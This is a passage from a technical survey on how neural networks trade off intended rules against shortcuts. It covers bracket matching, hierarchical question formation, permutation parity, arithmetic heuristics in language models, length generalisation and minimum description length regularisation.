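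Uniform attention hardly affected accuracy on familiar strings, probably because counting is enough there. A head that attends equally to every bracket averages them, which shows whether the two kinds are equally common. They are always equally common in the conflict strings, so the network's label depends on whatever else it computes. Li and colleagues propose that networks contain backup circuits that make up for the loss on familiar strings but are unreliable elsewhere.

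Across networks, changes in accuracy on familiar strings only weakly predicted changes in accuracy on conflict strings (correlation 0.24).

### Turning statements into questions

Linguists have studied a similar conflict between two rules for longer. To turn "The dog does bite" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. When a sentence has two auxiliary verbs, as in "The dog that doesn't bark does bite", the speaker moves the one in the main clause, giving "Does the dog that doesn't bark bite?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on how the clauses fit together. A linear rule that moves the first auxiliary in the sentence would give "Doesn't the dog that bark does bite?"

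McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on questions for which both rules give the same answer, because the main auxiliary was always the first one in the sentence. The training set also contained statements to copy unchanged, some of which had a clause after the subject, as in the example about the dog. Sentences of this kind therefore appeared in training, but the networks never had to turn one into a question. This partly avoids the problem with over-long strings, which are unfamiliar to the model as well as making the two rules conflict.

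The results depended on details with no obvious connection to grammar. A GRU chose the main auxiliary 78 per cent of the time with one kind of attention and 17 per cent with another. LSTMs chose it at most 5 per cent of the time. Among simple recurrent networks that differed only in their random seeds, the figure ranged from 17 to 90 per cent.

McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference between GRUs and LSTMs to counting. The values in an LSTM's memory can grow without limit, which helps it count, and counting words may make a rule about word order easier to learn. When the researchers limited these values, the LSTM's preference for the main auxiliary rose from 5 to 43 per cent.

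In a second task, the network changes a verb from past to present, which requires making it singular or plural. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with "zebra", and the linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". Every network that read the words in order made the verb agree with the nearest noun, including those that had favoured the main auxiliary in questions. Only a network whose connections matched the correct grammatical tree of each sentence followed the hierarchical rule in both tasks.

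These percentages are for the first word of the question, which is enough to tell the rules apart. Except for the tree-based network, the models almost never got the whole question right on these sentences, so a correct first word doesn't show that a network carried out the complete transformation. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) gave several kinds of network a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Some of these networks favoured the hierarchical rule without being given trees, and one averaged 32 per cent accuracy on complete questions.

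### The hierarchical rule can arrive late

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) extended these tests to transformers and found a strong preference for the linear rule. Earlier researchers had stopped training once accuracy on familiar sentences levelled off, but Murty, Sharma and colleagues continued for 300,000 steps in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). Average accuracy on the conflict sentences rose to about 80 per cent on tasks where earlier work had reported less than 20. Networks of medium depth did best, much like the two-layer bracket networks.

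The transformers differed in training objective as well as training time. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the earlier transformers learned to predict only the question, whereas those of Murty and colleagues learned to predict every word, including those of the original statement. When Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives, only predicting every word led consistently to the hierarchical rule.

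Ahuja and colleagues looked for each rule inside a single transformer by switching off some attention heads and leaving all other weights unchanged. After 15,000 training steps, the complete network chose the main auxiliary in 30 per cent of conflict sentences. With one set of heads switched off, it did so in all of them. With a different set switched off, it never chose the main auxiliary in conflict sentences but still got every familiar sentence right, as the linear rule would.

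A subnetwork for the linear rule appeared after about 6,000 steps. One for the hierarchical rule appeared after about 9,000, when the complete network still scored only 5 per cent. Both could be found for most of the remaining training. The network's overall behaviour moved towards the hierarchical rule, but the linear subnetwork didn't disappear.

This search could create the behaviour it is meant to find, because it chooses which heads to keep by their effect on conflict sentences. Ahuja and colleagues tried the same search on untrained networks, and it failed. It also found no linear subnetwork in networks trained on the 100,000 ambiguous examples plus 10,000 that only the hierarchical rule fits, even after they tried 128 settings of the search. These controls make it likely that the networks trained only on ambiguous examples contained both rules. It is less clear whether the networks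 implemented the two rules separately, because the subnetworks could share heads and used the same remaining weights. In networks with a single head per layer, the search on average found neither subnetwork.

### One per cent of the data can change the rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the ambiguous questions and changed only the statements that the network had to copy. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb ("The dog that doesn't bark does bite"), which linguists call centre embedding. In others, any extra clause came at the end. They trained 50 transformers with different random seeds on each mixture of the two kinds of statement.

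| Statements to copy | Typical result on conflict questions |
|---|---|
| None | No network learned the hierarchical rule |
| All with the clause at the end | No network learned the hierarchical rule; accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing |
| 99% at the end, 1% in the middle | Linear rule |
| 99% in the middle, 1% at the end | Hierarchical rule much less likely than with 100% in the middle |
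| All in the middle | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

Every network had perfect accuracy on familiar questions, and none of the training questions favoured either rule. Which rule a network followed depended on the copying task, even though copying doesn't require moving an auxiliary. Qin and colleagues reason that a network predicting each word of a centre-embedded sentence must track which verb belongs to which subject, and that grouping words into clauses is more efficient than relying on nearby words because the distance between subject and verb varies.

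In the row with 1 per cent centre-embedded sentences, networks followed the linear rule where they had previously guessed. Without those sentences, the training data contains no clauses between a subject and its verb, so a network may not apply any rule when one appears. A few varied examples seem to be enough for it to process such sentences like any others, but not enough to teach it the hierarchical rule.

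When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, the number of grammatical patterns in them also affected whether networks extended the hierarchical rule to new patterns. With fewer than five patterns, networks applied the rule only to those they had seen. With about 5 to 20, their behaviour was unstable, and with at least 50, they reliably applied the rule to unseen patterns too.

Qin and colleagues measured instability by saving each network every 2,000 steps and averaging how much its accuracy on the conflict questions changed between saves. A network that stays at 0 or 100 per cent has an instability of zero, and one that alternates between 20 and 80 per cent has an instability of 60 points. In the mixtures with enough variety, every stable network finished at 0 or 100 per cent. The networks with scores in between were still switching between the rules.

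This refines the claim that rule-following is categorical. A network can settle on a rule, but some never do, and their final score depends on when training stops. Accuracy on familiar questions was stable throughout, so it did not reveal this instability. Stability alone doesn't show that a network has learned a general rule, since the networks trained on very few patterns were also stable.

### How far indirect evidence reaches

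In Qin and colleagues' experiment, evidence from copying affected how networks formed questions, perhaps because both tasks used the same words and kinds of sentence. McCoy and colleagues had trained a GRU on questions and verb changes together, with clear evidence for the hierarchical rule in only one task. They found that this evidence had little effect on the other task unless the sentences in both had the same form.

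Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, tested whether evidence carries over between languages. They trained transformers on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text in one language, then on English text stripped of sentences that show whether a verb agrees with its subject or with the nearest noun. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which the model preferred the grammatical English sentence, where guessing would score 50%.

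| First language | No clear evidence in first language | Clear evidence in first language |
|---|---|---|
| English | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| German | 52.8 | 54.5 |
| Russian | 51.1 | 52.1 |
| Japanese | 51.2 | 51.8 |

The gains from another language were small. Transfer depended on shared vocabulary, and it failed when Yamaguchi and colleagues used English in both stages but gave its tokens different IDs in each. A network can evidently learn that one set of sentences has a hierarchical structure without generalizing this to language as a whole.

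### A head that predicts the rule but doesn't carry it out

Li and colleagues repeated their search for clues in 79 question-forming transformers, which were trained by Qin and colleagues' method and differed almost only in their random seeds. They looked for attention heads that attend strongly to the main auxiliary just before the model starts the question. In sentences like those in the training data, the main auxiliary is also the first, so this attention alone doesn't show which rule the model follows.

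Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head in their first three layers, and these 59 were more likely to follow the hierarchical rule on conflict sentences. But when Li and colleagues removed the heads, the average score changed by less than one percentage point with either of the two methods they used, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect.

Other parts of the network may perform the same function, or the heads may form alongside the rule without contributing to it. Either way, a head can help predict which rule a network will follow, even if altering that head wouldn't change the outcome.

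### When models blend two cues

Bau and Andreas (2021), in *How Do Neural Sequence Models Generalize?*, found a more gradual mixture in models trained to predict the next word. They gave the models unlikely sentence openings, such as "After we ate the pizza, the pizza ate", in which the last word and the earlier words suggest different continuations.

Bau and Andreas compared the models' predictions with those of two simple predictors. The local one uses only the last word. The global one ignores the last word and uses everything before it. They also tried two ways of blending the predictors. One takes a weighted average of their probabilities. The other, called log-linear interpolation, multiplies them:

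p(w) ∝ p_global(w)^a × p_local(w)^b

Here w is a possible next word, a and b are the weights of the two cues, and ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The invented numbers below show the difference when the cues have equal weight (a = b = ½).

| Next word | Global cue | Local cue | Average | Log-linear blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
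| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.375 | 0.30 |

The global cue favours A and the local cue favours C. The log-linear blend favours B, which both cues give some probability but neither ranks first. A model that blends cues this way can therefore give an answer that neither cue would produce alone.

Log-linear blends fitted the models' predictions slightly better than averages did, and often much better than either cue alone. In English, the best fit gave the cues about equal weight. In Finnish and Chinese, the global cue had more weight, while in artificial languages the local cue alone fitted well. In several cases, the blend predicted a model's output almost as well as a second network trained on the same data did. Bau and Andreas chose the weights that best fitted the test examples, which makes the blends' fit look better than it is, but probably only slightly, because there were so few weights to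 adjust.

The better fit from averaging the cues suggests that the models combine them within a single prediction, rather than following only the local cue on some inputs and only the global cue on others. If a model followed each cue half of the time, and the cues disagreed equally in both halves, an equal average would fit no better than either cue alone under the measure Bau and Andreas used.

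Noise during training slightly changed how much the models relied on each cue. Replacing random input words tended to make them rely more on the global cue, as one might expect if the last word becomes less reliable, and dropout in the hidden states made them rely more on the local cue. In the natural languages, however, word replacement also made the models more like one that ignores context, so it may only have weakened their use of all the preceding words.

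### Why some models choose and others blend

Bau and Andreas proved that a simple kind of model is expected to blend the two cues. The model has an adjustable score for each last word, each earlier context and each combination of the two, and a penalty on the squares of these scores keeps them small. In an unlikely opening, the combination never occurred in training, so the penalty leaves its score at zero. The model then adds the scores for the last word and the earlier context, which amounts to multiplying probabilities.

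The proof requires each cue to predict the next word almost as well as both together. If the average loss from using only one is less than ε and the strength of the penalty is λ, the model's probabilities differ from the blend by less than e^(4ε/λ) − 1. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 1, this bound is about 0.04. With both at 0.1, the bound is above 50, which is too large to constrain a probability. Bau and Andreas present the result as a partial explanation, since real networks don't start with a ready-made feature for each context.

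That last assumption may explain much of the contrast with the bracket networks. Each rule alone predicts every label in the bracket training data, so a model with both rules available from the start should blend them too. The weights in Models P and Q illustrate this for training strings of a single length, when only the sum of the weights matters. The squares of 3 and 1 add up to 10, and those of 2 and 2 add up to 8, so a penalty on squares would favour an even split, and the two signals would cancel out on a conflict input. Li and colleagues' networks mostly didn't blend the rules, even with weight decay. They had to learn how to check each rule, and once a network gets every label right by counting, training does little to make it learn to check nesting.

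In ordinary text, the last word and the earlier words each carry some information about what comes next, so a model that combines them predicts better throughout training. A model is therefore more likely to blend two cues, instead of following only one, when neither is enough on its own.

Whether a model appears to follow only one rule also depends on what researchers measure. Li and colleagues recorded a true-or-false label and Qin and colleagues recorded a single auxiliary, whereas Bau and Andreas compared probabilities for every possible next word. If a network adds two signals of fixed strength, the stronger one always determines the answer, so the network appears to follow only one rule even though the weaker signal is still present. Ahuja and colleagues' linear subnetwork may be such a weaker signal. The probabilities can reveal a weaker signal, as with the length term in Model P.

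The copying task falls between these cases. The rule determines exactly when to stop, at the end of the source, while the length of the output only narrows the stopping point to ten places. A network might use length as partial evidence early in training and still rely on it somewhat after learning the rule. Training the same copying network from many seeds would show whether early stopping is all-or-nothing or varies smoothly across networks. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) did this for addition, testing on sums longer than those in training. At many model sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that handled them poorly.

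## Can a rule and a shortcut share one computation?

Most of the bracket networks that settled on a rule used one of the two and ignored the other. But a shortcut can also be one step in carrying out the rule, as Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, which studied language models that track the order of a set of objects through a long series of rearrangements.

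### Rearranging three objects

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Composing permutations means applying them one after another. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects gives BAC, and then swapping the last two gives BCA. Doing the same two swaps in reverse gives CAB, so the order matters.

Any permutation can be built up from swaps of two objects. Its parity is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd if it takes an odd number. The six possible orders of three objects divide equally:

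| Swaps from ABC | Possible orders |
|---|---|
| Even number | ABC, BCA, CAB |
| Odd number | BAC, ACB, CBA |

A network can find the parity of the final order by counting the odd permutations in the series, regardless of their sequence. Parity narrows the six possible orders to three. The network needs a second computation, which does depend on the sequence, to determine which of the three is correct.

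Parity is only a partial cue, since a network that used nothing else would guess the right order one time in three. But it can never conflict with the rule, because the parity of the correct answer is a fact about the task at every length, whereas a length pattern such as "no output has more than 40 letters" is false for some valid inputs.

### Two ways to find the final order

Li, Guo and Andreas trained models to predict the order of a set of objects after each permutation in a series of 100. They used a million series for three objects and a million for five. Five objects have 120 possible orders, 60 of each parity. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, an openly available language model with 160 million parameters that had already been trained on ordinary text.

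The models consistently learned one of two methods that need far fewer layers than the obvious one, which is to apply the permutations one at a time. In a transformer, each step of the obvious method would need its own layer, so a series of 100 permutations would take about 100 layers. The models showed no sign of using it.

The first is the associative algorithm, which combines neighbouring stretches of the series. Suppose the series swaps the first two of three objects, then the last two, and then repeats both swaps. The first layer combines the four swaps into two pairs, each of which moves the first object to the end. The second layer combines the two pairs into one permutation that turns ABC into CAB, the same result as doing the four swaps one by one. Each layer doubles the length of the stretches, so seven layers can cover 128 permutations.

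The second is the parity-associative algorithm. The model computes the parity in its first few layers, then uses the doubling method for the remaining information. With three objects, the remaining information is which of three pairs the order belongs to, for example ABC with BAC, BCA with CBA, or CAB with ACB. Each pair contains one even and one odd order, so the model needs both the pair and the parity to identify the order. When Li, Guo and Andreas plotted the hidden states of these models, the six orders lay at the corners of a triangular prism. One direction separated odd from even, and the other two separated the pairs. The pairings varied from model to model.

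### How to tell the two apart

The two algorithms leave different traces in the hidden states. Li, Guo and Andreas trained one set of probes to read the final order and another to read its parity. They also did activation patching with two series that differed only in the first permutation. They ran the model on the altered series, replaced one layer's hidden states at every position up to a chosen point with those from the original series, and checked whether the model gave its original answer.

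| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the final order | Accuracy rises roughly exponentially with depth | Same |
| Probe for parity | Fails in every layer, or in all but the last | Succeeds from an early layer |
| Patching, when both series have the same parity | Deeper layers need a much longer restored stretch | Same |
| Patching, when they have different parities | Same as above | After the early layers, the answer has the wrong parity unless nearly everything is restored |

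The restored stretch has to grow because the model moves information about the first permutation to later positions as it combines longer stretches. In the parity-associative models, parity reaches the last position by about the third to fifth layer. After that point, restoring earlier positions can repair the other part of the answer but not the parity, and the model's errors matched this pattern. This is good evidence that these models use the parity they encode, because the intervention changed one part of the answer without changing the other.

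Probing and patching always agreed on which class a model belonged to. Li, Guo and Andreas describe the patterns these methods detect as necessary but not sufficient signs of the algorithms, so the real computation may be messier. They also found attention heads in the early layers of parity-associative models that favoured odd permutations. In a three-object parity-associative model, the strongest of these heads favoured them at 90 per cent of the lengths tested, compared with 3 per cent for the highest-scoring head in an associative model.

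### What the shortcut costs, and what decides whether a model uses it

Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length of their training sequences, and then accuracy fell steeply. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full order dropped below 98 per cent at the same length. In parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate at longer lengths than the full order did. Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-associative models did.

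In another experiment, five models trained on the first 10 permutations of each series, then on the first 25, 50 and 100. All five mastered lengths up to 25. At that stage, the two that became associative could already handle 50, but the three that became parity-associative couldn't. The parity shortcut is always correct, so the weakness must lie in the rest of the model's computation. Li, Guo and Andreas suspect that the rest relies on something brittle, perhaps memorised combinations.

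Changing only the order of the training examples could change which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models divided about equally between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models mostly learned the associative algorithm if they were pretrained on text and the parity-associative algorithm if they started from random weights. The number of parameters had little effect.

An earlier training task could determine which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. Models with random weights always learned the associative algorithm if they first learned to predict the next item in artificial documents where some permutations tended to occur together. Training first on documents of random permutations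 had no effect. The researchers don't explain why documents with co-occurring permutations have this influence. Qin and colleagues saw a similar effect, in which learning to copy statements changed how their networks formed questions.

Li, Guo and Andreas also added a training objective that made an early layer encode the parity. Models usually handled longer sequences if that layer also had to encode the current permutation. Without this requirement, computing parity early may interfere by displacing information that later layers need.

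### When only the parity is right

*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) examined what a model outputs once its exact tracking has failed, using small transformers trained from random weights on the same kind of task. With three objects, the parity was still almost always right late in the series, and when it was right, the exact order was right 33.3 per cent of the time. With four objects, which have 12 orders of each parity, the exact order was right 8.3 per cent of the time, or one in 12. A model that tracks the parity and guesses among the orders with that parity would be expected to get these scores.

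Coarse classes other than parity can also survive. In one task, Zhang and Li used only the 12 even permutations of four objects, so parity gave no information about the final order. These permutations fall into three classes of four, and the class of the final order again doesn't depend on the sequence in which the permutations are applied. One transformer identified the class 99.96 per cent of the time but the exact order only 24.98 per cent of the time, spreading its probability almost evenly over the four members of the class.

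Shuffling the earlier permutations hardly changed the outputs of most of these models, which suggests that they were using only how often each permutation had occurred. Zhang and Li proved that the accuracy of any method that uses only these frequencies exceeds 1/f by at most (1 − 1/f) × √((t + 3) / 2^(t+1)), where f is the number of orders in each class and t is the length of the series. For three objects, f is 3, so the limit is below 34 per cent after 17 permutations and approaches one third as the series grows.

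More training didn't necessarily help. One transformer trained on four objects for five million steps tracked the exact order for only nine permutations, but from the 17th to the 100th it still got the parity right 99.67 per cent of the time. The standard transformers had four layers, and the doubling method covers at most 16 permutations in four layers, so they may have had no alternative to the shortcut for much of the series.

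In recurrent networks, partial solutions were usually a stage on the way to the full rule. LSTMs and GRUs that tracked the even permutations of five objects went through a period in which they encoded the positions of two objects but not of the other three. That leaves three possible even permutations, and accuracy stayed near one third. When Zhang and Li replaced the values along the few directions that encoded those two positions with values from another series, 90.0 to 99.9 per cent of the next 50 predictions followed the replacement, so the networks were using this partial state to make predictions. All six networks later tracked the full order almost perfectly, although one LSTM then lost the ability.

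### One mechanism, or one for each length?

The associative algorithm uses the same operation at every layer, but each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights. A model may therefore have to learn to combine pairs in one layer and, largely separately, to combine stretches of four in the next. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so whatever it learns about one step is available at all the others.

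Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how much learning carries over between lengths. In their main task, a network adds a list of numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 5. They found the smallest training set that was enough for lists of one length, repeated this for each length, and added up the results. Then they found how many examples a single network needed to learn all the lengths together. The sharing factor κ is the first total divided by the second:

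κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

Here N₂ is the number of examples needed for lists of two numbers, and so on up to the longest length, L. If κ is well above 1, examples of one length help with others. If κ is about 1, a joint network needs about as many examples as separate networks do in total. If κ is below 1, the lengths interfere with each other.

The table shows how many examples each network needed to learn remainders after division by 5. Each network used the format that suited it best. The transformer wrote out the running totals after reading the whole list, and the LSTM gave a running total after each number.

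| Network | Length 5 only | Length 10 only | All lengths from 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 33 | 30 | about 1,100 |
| LSTM | 95 | 70 | 107 |

The transformer's sharing factor was 0.28, so one network for all nine lengths needed about three and a half times as many examples as nine separate networks combined. In the other formats, the transformer's factor was about 1 or lower. The LSTM's factor was well above 1 in the format shown here. The contrast between the transformer and the LSTM also held for permutations of five objects and for transformers built like Llama 3 and Pythia.

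High sharing coincided with generalisation to longer lists. On lists twice as long as any in training, LSTMs that gave running totals were perfect or nearly so in most settings, while the transformers scored close to chance in every setting. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Recurrent networks that tracked parity came to merge the hidden states of different histories that call for the same future behaviour. In a transformer, this merging was not clearly visible in the hidden states, but something similar appeared in its attention.

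The sharing factor is indirect evidence, because Ebrahimi and colleagues counted examples and didn't look for separate mechanisms inside the networks. A transformer might reuse most of a computation and still need extra examples to find the right positions at each length. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gives a similar hint about a much larger model. The paper tested a formula for how errors in addition grow with the length of the numbers. The formula fitted two language models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. When the prompt made all three follow a fixed digit-by-digit procedure, it fitted Gemini Pro too. The paper suggests that Gemini Pro had been using different algorithms for different lengths.

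If a copying network had length-specific mechanisms, we would need to interpret its stopping too early differently. Models P and Q, the invented networks that decide when to stop copying TRAINED, each have one copying rule and a separate term for the usual length. A network with length-specific mechanisms might instead have ten procedures, one for each length from 31 to 40 letters, and none for a string of 45. It would then have no general rule for a length habit to override, as would a network with a separate copying rule for each position.

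Copying may not work this way, because each copied letter depends on a single source letter, whereas a running total depends on every number so far. The SCAN transformers also showed some ability beyond the training lengths under forced continuation. Researchers could measure the sharing factor for copying separately for the letters and the EOS token. If learning carried over between lengths for the letters but not for EOS, "one rule plus a length habit" would be a fair description.

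### Arithmetic from many partial cues

In the parity-associative models, one shortcut supports one exact computation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) described an extreme version, in which models produce the answer from partial cues alone. They studied how four language models, including Llama3-8B, answered short problems such as 226 − 68 without writing out intermediate steps.

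About 200 neurons per layer in the second half of Llama3-8B were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Suppose a second, hypothetical neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, and a third raised the scores of answers between 130 and 165. Each neuron would raise the scores of several answers, but only 158 would be raised by all three.

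Nikankin and colleagues tested this by switching off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which that type's pattern applied, and by less on other problems. The model had slightly more relevant neurons on the problems it got wrong than on those it got right, but together they promoted the correct answer less strongly. The researchers also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and found that these neurons accumulated gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

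Later work questions whether such a collection is unorganised. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers below 100 and found that the models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, like the hands of a clock. To add two numbers, a model in effect turns the hands for one by the amount of the other. Patching in only a fitted version of this representation restored the answer almost as well as patching in the complete hidden state.

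Several partial answers can make up one reusable method. A neuron that responds to every result ending in 8 would look like a separate heuristic on its own, but it could also be responding to a position on a circle that represents numbers and repeats every 10. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that fall into groups, each computing the sum modulo a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. The model uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

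None of this shows that language models add column by column, as children learn to. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) looked for the carry, the 1 that passes to the next column when a column adds up to 10 or more. Probes could read carries from the hidden states of Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then replaced hidden states with those from a problem with the opposite carry, using pairs of problems in which the swap should change exactly one digit of the answer. The swap didn't produce the predicted answer in any of 64 pairs. A more flexible method, which learned what part of the hidden state to swap, succeeded in at most 12.5 per cent of pairs. The carry may be spread out in a way these methods miss, or the model may not use it in that form.

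*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) also notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), Lindsey and colleagues proposed a division of this kind in 2025, with one pathway for a number's rough size and another for its finer detail. That would resemble the division between parity and the rest of the answer in the permutation models.

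### A count that fades as the list grows

Length can also cause errors in a network that has learned no pattern about length. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. This left so few connections that the researchers could trace how a model performs a simple task, such as closing a list with "]" if it is flat or "]]" if it is nested inside another.

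The model does this in three steps. It marks each opening bracket, an attention head averages these marks over all the text so far, and a second head responds only if the average is high enough. The model uses the average as a proxy for nesting depth, but the average also depends on how long the text so far is. In the invented example below, the second head responds only if the average is above 0.15.

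| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] (right) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] (right) |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ] (wrong) |
| Comment with a stray "[", then a flat list | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from their account of the circuit, then produced them in the model. Long nested lists also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability, so the weakness isn't limited to models with few connections.

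The model can make the error on long lists without having learned a habit from the data, such as "long lists are usually flat", although the outputs alone could suggest one. Length enters the computation only because the head divides by the number of tokens. A probe might still recover the list's length from the hidden states, but removing that information wouldn't correct the answer if the averaging stayed the same.

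The two explanations predict different results when a long comment with no brackets comes before a short nested list. The averaging head takes in the whole text, so the comment should also weaken the depth signal. A habit about long lists should have no effect, because the list is still short. The stray-bracket error already favours the averaging explanation, since it occurs on a flat list whose length hasn't changed.

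## What decides whether the rule or the regularity prevails?

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the training data. For most sequence models, each correct token adds −log₂ p bits to the loss, where p is the probability the network gave that token. A probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a probability of one quarter adds 2. One can therefore calculate a regularity's value during training as the number of bits it removes from the loss beyond those the rule already removes.

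### What a length pattern is worth

In copying, the source determines where the output ends. A network that follows the rule perfectly gives EOS a probability of 1 after the last letter and 0 before it. Its stopping decisions then add nothing to the loss, so a length pattern can't reduce it further.

A pattern in the lengths of the training strings is still useful while the network is learning the rule. Suppose the network copies a 35-letter string and, at each of the 36 points where it must continue or stop, gives the right choice a probability of 99 per cent. These decisions add 0.52 bits to the loss. If all training strings have 31 to 40 letters, the first 31 decisions are always to continue, and learning this reduces the loss by 0.45 bits. Once the rule alone gives the right choice a probability of 99.99 per cent, the same knowledge reduces the loss by only 0.0045 bits. The network can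 therefore learn a length pattern early. Later training does little to strengthen the pattern, but also little to remove it, because it causes no errors on training strings.

Using length reduces the loss more in Newman and colleagues' bracket task, where no training string with a depth limit of 4 ended before its 88th bracket. Suppose a string has no unclosed brackets at ten points before the 88th bracket, and ends at the eleventh such point. A network that ignores length does best on this string by giving EOS a probability of 1/11 each time. Its loss is then 1.4 bits for continuing ten times and 3.5 bits for stopping. A network that has learned the minimum length avoids the 1.4 bits, and if it also raises the probability of EOS to 1/2 at the eleventh point, it reduces its loss by another 2.5 bits.

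A network can't achieve this improvement without tracking length, however well it matches brackets. The length pattern is informative, and a good model of these strings should include it, even though it harmed bracket matching on longer strings.

### When the correct network doesn't have the lowest loss

Sampling also leaves chance patterns in a training set. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, studied their effect on networks learning strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aaabbb. They built a small LSTM by hand that gives the right probabilities at every length, then trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings. The best trained network was trained on strings with at most 21 a's and handled strings with up to 72 correctly. At 73, its count had drifted enough that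 it accepted strings with one b too few.

These networks barely differ on the usual loss. The hand-built network and the best of the trained ones both scored 0.358. Another, trained without early stopping or penalties, scored 0.357, but it got only about 65 per cent of the predictable tokens right on strings with up to 1,500 a's.

A wrong network can score better than a correct one by fitting chance variation in the sample. In Lan and colleagues' data, the true chance of adding no further pair of letters is 30 per cent. If this happens to occur in 32 per cent of a sample of 1,000 such choices, a network that predicts 32 per cent encodes the whole sample in about 1.4 fewer bits than one that predicts 30 per cent.

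The standard remedy adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, based on either their absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2, which is closely related to weight decay). This penalty disfavors the hand-built network, which needs weights of 127 or more to keep its count exact. With the weakest L1 penalty that Lan and colleagues tried, the total loss, including the penalty, was about 250 around the hand-built network and about 17 around the best trained one.

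They propose minimum description length instead. The quantity to minimise is

|H| + |D:H|

where |H| is the number of bits needed to write down the network and |D:H| is the number needed to write down the data with the network's help, which is the ordinary loss. They write each weight as a fraction, so simple fractions are cheap whatever their size. In the example above, storing 0.32 as 8/25 takes about six bits more than storing 0.3 as 3/10. It saves only 1.4 bits of data, so it isn't worth storing. By this measure the hand-built network wins, with about 3,920 against 5,880. Lan and colleagues could search only small regions around each network, so a wrong network with an even lower total may exist elsewhere.

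In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) tested whether recurrent networks that solve six formal languages stay correct when a genetic algorithm alters their weights. The algorithm makes random changes and keeps the networks that score better. The table shows, for three of the languages, the percentage by which the final loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical best.

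| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Two types of bracket | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Small fragment of English | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, also moved correct networks away from the solution. On one type of bracket, the excess loss started at 0.8 per cent and rose to 1.0 per cent without a penalty, 5.0 per cent with L1 and 4.4 per cent with L2. The penalties also worsened the fit to the training data, so the larger drift came from the penalties and not from overfitting. Abudy and colleagues tried only one penalty strength in this test, and they couldn't include description length because gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly with the weights.

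The minimum description length objective can produce exact solutions when used with other search methods. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) used it to train networks on several counting languages and on addition, and proved that some of the networks were correct for inputs of any length.

Minimising description length would leave the maximum length out of a copying network, because storing it takes bits and saves none once the network has learned the rule perfectly. In the bracket example, it would favour tracking length if there were enough training strings, since tracking saves up to 3.8 bits per string. Abudy and colleagues' entire network for equal numbers of a's and b's, including its counter, takes 139 bits. A length counter of that size would save more bits than it takes to store after about 40 strings.

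Minimising description length selects a shortcut over the intended rule if the shortcut fits the data equally well and has a shorter description.

### A rule that can't reach every training example

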